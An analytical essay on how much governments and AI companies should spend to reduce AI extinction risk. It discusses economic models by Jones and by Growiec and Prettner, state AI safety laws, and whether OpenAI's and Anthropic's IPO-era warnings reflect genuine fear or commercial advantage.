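The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The US lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. But people stayed at home because the virus was already killing people around them, and staying at home worked immediately. Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount.

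Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, therefore builds a model in which a disaster may strike once, in about ten years. If a country spends n years' worth of GDP on prevention before then, the remaining risk is

p × [1 − m + m × (1 − f)ⁿ]

Here p is the risk with no spending, m is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and f is the fraction of that share that one year of GDP would remove. Jones starts with p at 1% and both m and f at one half. He finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

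If p is only 0.5%, the best share of GDP falls to 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%. If people also care about one future generation, it rises to 29.5%. Jones ran ten million simulations with p anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

These shares seem far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The equations in the March 2025 draft appear to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. With all ten years of costs included, 15.8% is the right share for a country facing a 10% risk, and a country facing a 1% risk should spend nothing. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds roughly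 2.4%, so the optimal share would probably be zero in most of the simulations too.

In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with AI's help, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) uses the uncorrected figures to argue that funding is more than a thousand times too low.

A budget of zero isn't sensible either, because it depends on Jones's guess about what the first few billion dollars would achieve. With his starting values, $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by only about one in a million. If $10 billion could instead cut a 1% risk to 0.99%, it would save American lives worth $340 billion. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, and this uncertainty matters more than the differences between most forecasts of doom.

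### How much risk would be worth taking for growth

A government could also stop AI development, but it would lose the growth that AI might bring. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones examines what one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised growth to 10% a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his conclusion that the growth is worth the risk only if extra consumption loses its value slowly or AI also makes people live much longer.

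As a rough calculation, if the life of someone with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about 4.5 times what an average American consumes. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2, then even unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life only from 4.5 to 5.5 times today's consumption. A person should then refuse any gamble with more than an 18% chance of death, however rich the survivors become. The value of a longer life has no such limit, so someone who expected AI to give them 80 more years instead of 40 might reasonably accept a risk of up to 50%.

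The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask the same question for humanity as a whole in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and AI-driven growth of 30% a year that carries some chance of killing everyone at the start. If γ is 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% if γ is 1.5, a value they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% if γ is 2.

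Much of that caution comes from an assumption about consumption, which Growiec and Prettner measure in multiples of a bare minimum at which life is no better than death. Their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times the minimum, as if the average person consumed $47,000 a year and the minimum were $1. People that far above the minimum already have nearly everything that money can give them, so they have little reason to take risks for more growth. The table shows what the 0.28% becomes at higher minimums, with γ still at 1.5.

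| Minimum consumption per year | Value of a year of life, in years of today's consumption | Highest risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 430 | 0.28% |
| $100 | 41 | 2.8% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 9% |
| $4,400 | 4.5 | 20% |

The last row matches the $10 million value of life that US agencies use. So a planner who values life as those agencies do could accept a 20% risk of extinction in exchange for 30% growth, while Growiec and Prettner's planner refuses a 0.3% risk.

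There are good reasons to be more careful with humanity's survival than with one person's. Growiec and Prettner point out that when an individual dies, their children and everyone else live on. They also worry that a few politicians and company bosses who are unusually willing to take risks will decide for everybody. But governments that allow AI development aren't necessarily ignoring the economics, because reasonable assumptions can support either allowing it or not.

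Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The calculation assumes that paying eliminates the danger, so the figure is not a recommended budget.

### What governments and companies spend

Actual spending is small by nearly any of these standards. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have certainly grown. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into what became its AI Security Institute, which is large compared with the 2020 figure but tiny compared with the table's value for the median expert's forecast.

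Companies reveal little about their spending on AI safety. Anthropic didn't disclose in its IPO prospectus how much it spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The company had said earlier that about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety in one sample week in July.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing from SpaceXAI once all of it is running. As a rough guess, if half of that went to research and 6% of the research to safety, this one contract would pay for about $1.1 billion of safety work a year. That is over twenty times the estimate for the whole world in 2020, although companies can count a lot of ordinary product work as safety.

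The share is low compared with what others have asked for or promised. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured to work on keeping superhuman AI under control, but it disbanded the responsible team within a year. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also cites a call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

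Gan models how much a company might reduce risk by using a larger share of its computing power for safety. In his scenario the company starts with a 5% share, and the chance of losing control of AI is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 51%, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan built these figures from other people's judgments of the risk, so they aren't evidence that safety research works that well. But an executive who believed even the lower figures and changed nothing would be accepting an 11-point higher risk of catastrophe to avoid two months of worse service.

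### Laws and fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

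The fines are trivial for these companies. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it took in $1 million, the maximum fine, roughly every 16 minutes. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. If each life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths amount to a loss of $500 million, or 500 times the maximum fine. However, the fines are for failing to publish or report, and victims of a disaster could still sue.

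None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be. That makes sense if legislators want to know more before doing anything expensive and mainly fear accidents and misuse that most people would survive, but little sense if they think extinction is a serious possibility within ten years.

In June 2026 the federal government asked OpenAI to severely restrict the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Techzine. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a White House framework that would give officials up to 30 days to review the most advanced models before wider release. The framework comes from the Office of the National Cyber Director, so it is probably aimed mainly at hacking.

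### Why governments might do so little

Even the sceptics' 0.12% would justify spending much more than $50 million a year, so disbelief can explain the gap only if officials think the risk is far smaller still, or that the money would be wasted. Most legislators have probably never settled on a probability of extinction, and those who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that such numbers are too unreliable for policy would ignore them even if experts agreed.

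Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to kill everyone may still oppose paying for research because they doubt it will work. People with that view should want limits on AI development instead, so a legislator who opposes both funding and limits probably doesn't believe in the danger.

Some countries may spend little on reducing extinction risk because they hope that others will pay. Suppose $1 billion of research would cut the risk by one in 100,000, and that this reduction is worth $100 to each person. Denmark's six million people would gain $600 million, so Denmark should not fund the research alone. The United States would gain $34 billion, so it should fund all of the research even if no other country contributes. Free-riding therefore explains low spending by small countries but not by the US or China.

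Competition between countries explains a reluctance to slow down AI much better than it explains a reluctance to fund safety research. Other countries can use published safety research without harming whoever paid for it, but a country that slows its own AI industry may lose its lead to a rival. A government that fears AI could therefore refuse to slow down alone and still want a treaty. What it says in treaty negotiations, and whether it lets inspectors in, would then be much better evidence of its beliefs than its domestic laws.

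Companies have an even stronger reason to free-ride. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected valuation at more than $1 trillion. Suppose its owners believed there was a 25% chance of losing everything and cared only about their shares. Cutting that chance to 24.75% would be worth $2.5 billion to them and $8.5 trillion to Americans. A selfish owner who believed in the danger would therefore spend a tiny fraction of what the public should want spent on reducing it.

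Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If slowness is the main obstacle to AI policy, we should expect governments to act quickly after a frightening incident, as they did with lockdowns in 2020. If the main obstacle is disbelief, an ordinary hacking incident shouldn't change much, because someone can take AI hacking seriously without thinking it leads to extinction.

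### OpenAI's postponed share listing

Companies can send costly signals too. In an interview on 11 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI ruled out going public that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. He also said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

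OpenAI had commercial reasons to delay its IPO well before that. The Decoder reported, citing the *New York Times*, that OpenAI's advisers wanted to wait because technology markets were volatile and SpaceX shares had done badly after their listing. Altman also wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. By August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 and that the $122 billion raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*.

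So the delay is almost no evidence of what Altman believes. If a company that feared AI would have postponed with 95% probability, and a company that didn't would have done so with 90%, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. Still, OpenAI had said in June that some things would be easier to do as a private company, so safety may have been one reason all along.

Other evidence about OpenAI is just as weak, because the company sacrificed little to produce it. Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. OpenAI gave up nothing by including the word or by removing it. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability. An actual pause would be a real sacrifice if it let a competitor overtake the company.

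### Anthropic's listing and its warnings

Anthropic kept preparing its stock market listing while Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Wang and Soni point out that it also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after his essay. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* Zvi reads the company's share prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, so these actions may not be hypocritical. A company that fears AI but expects its rivals to continue would behave much like one that only wants to win.

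Zvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, including at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years. He also says the company's business plan depends on AI helping to build its successors, the development that most worries many safety researchers. The spending commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic expects AI to be enormously valuable, but weak evidence about whether it expects AI to be dangerous.

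Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse AI systems or let them operate with great autonomy. Few if any companies have given investors a similar warning.

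Lawyers have good reason to include such warnings whether or not executives believe them, because investors can sue over a risk that a company knew about and left out. The warnings contain no probability, so they can't turn out to be false. In September 2025 Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, although he was including severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems as well as extinction. Investors who read only the prospectus wouldn't learn of his estimate.

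In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on the US military's use of its models. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*), and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). The refusal is a costly signal that Anthropic will lose business to keep its rules, but it is not much evidence about extinction because the dispute was over what the military could do with the models.

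Giving outsiders access may be a better signal. In September Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees. A company that exaggerated the danger to impress investors, or hid how bad it was, would risk exposure by granting such access.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies that make them

Michael Burry, who had called the September warnings hype, gave four reasons for thinking them self-serving. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI*, a Greek report, lists them:

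- Chatbots won't become artificial general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow down.
- Competitors are catching up, and a slowdown protects whoever is ahead.
- Share listings need publicity, and "we're so powerful we could be dangerous" provides it.
- Companies that are slowing down anyway can present it as a choice, now that their listings seem to be slipping.

Only the first reason bears on whether AI is dangerous, and later results have undermined it. Burry said language models would never really reason, but OpenAI's models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The other reasons are about motives. The last fits OpenAI's postponement well, since the company was already planning the delay in June and gave a safety reason for it in September.

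In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a narrower charge, calling this "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves.

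Both explanations can be true at once. An executive might sincerely fear AI and also notice that the remedy would hurt his competitors. But the explanations predict different behaviour in several situations.

| What to look at | If fear drives the warnings | If advantage drives them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the warnings began | Years before any listing | Close to a listing | Anthropic has warned for years |
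| The share prospectus | Plain about the danger | Boasts of dangerous power | Brief and cautious |
| Rules the company supports | Bind the leaders most | Burden small rivals most | Mixed |
| Private messages | Match the public warnings | Mock or ignore them | Little is public |
| Warnings after shares start trading | Continue even if the price falls | Fade | Too early to tell |

The best evidence against Burry's theory that danger is a sales pitch is how long ago the warnings began. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* makes this point about Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus also counts against the theory. A sales pitch would be most useful there, but Zvi complains that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. This counts against the view that Anthropic is completely candid, but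 it counts more against the view that it is selling fear.

The state laws don't fit the capture theory especially well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but the law's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they don't burden small competitors. Still, a large company can easily afford the paperwork, so supporting the law wasn't much of a sacrifice.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a much sharper test, depending on which companies had to wait. If it applied only to a company whose new model was far ahead, it would give competitors two or three months to catch up, so a leader who supported it would be giving something up. If every company had to wait each time it improved its own models, the leader would keep its lead, and Sacks would have a stronger case even if the danger were real.
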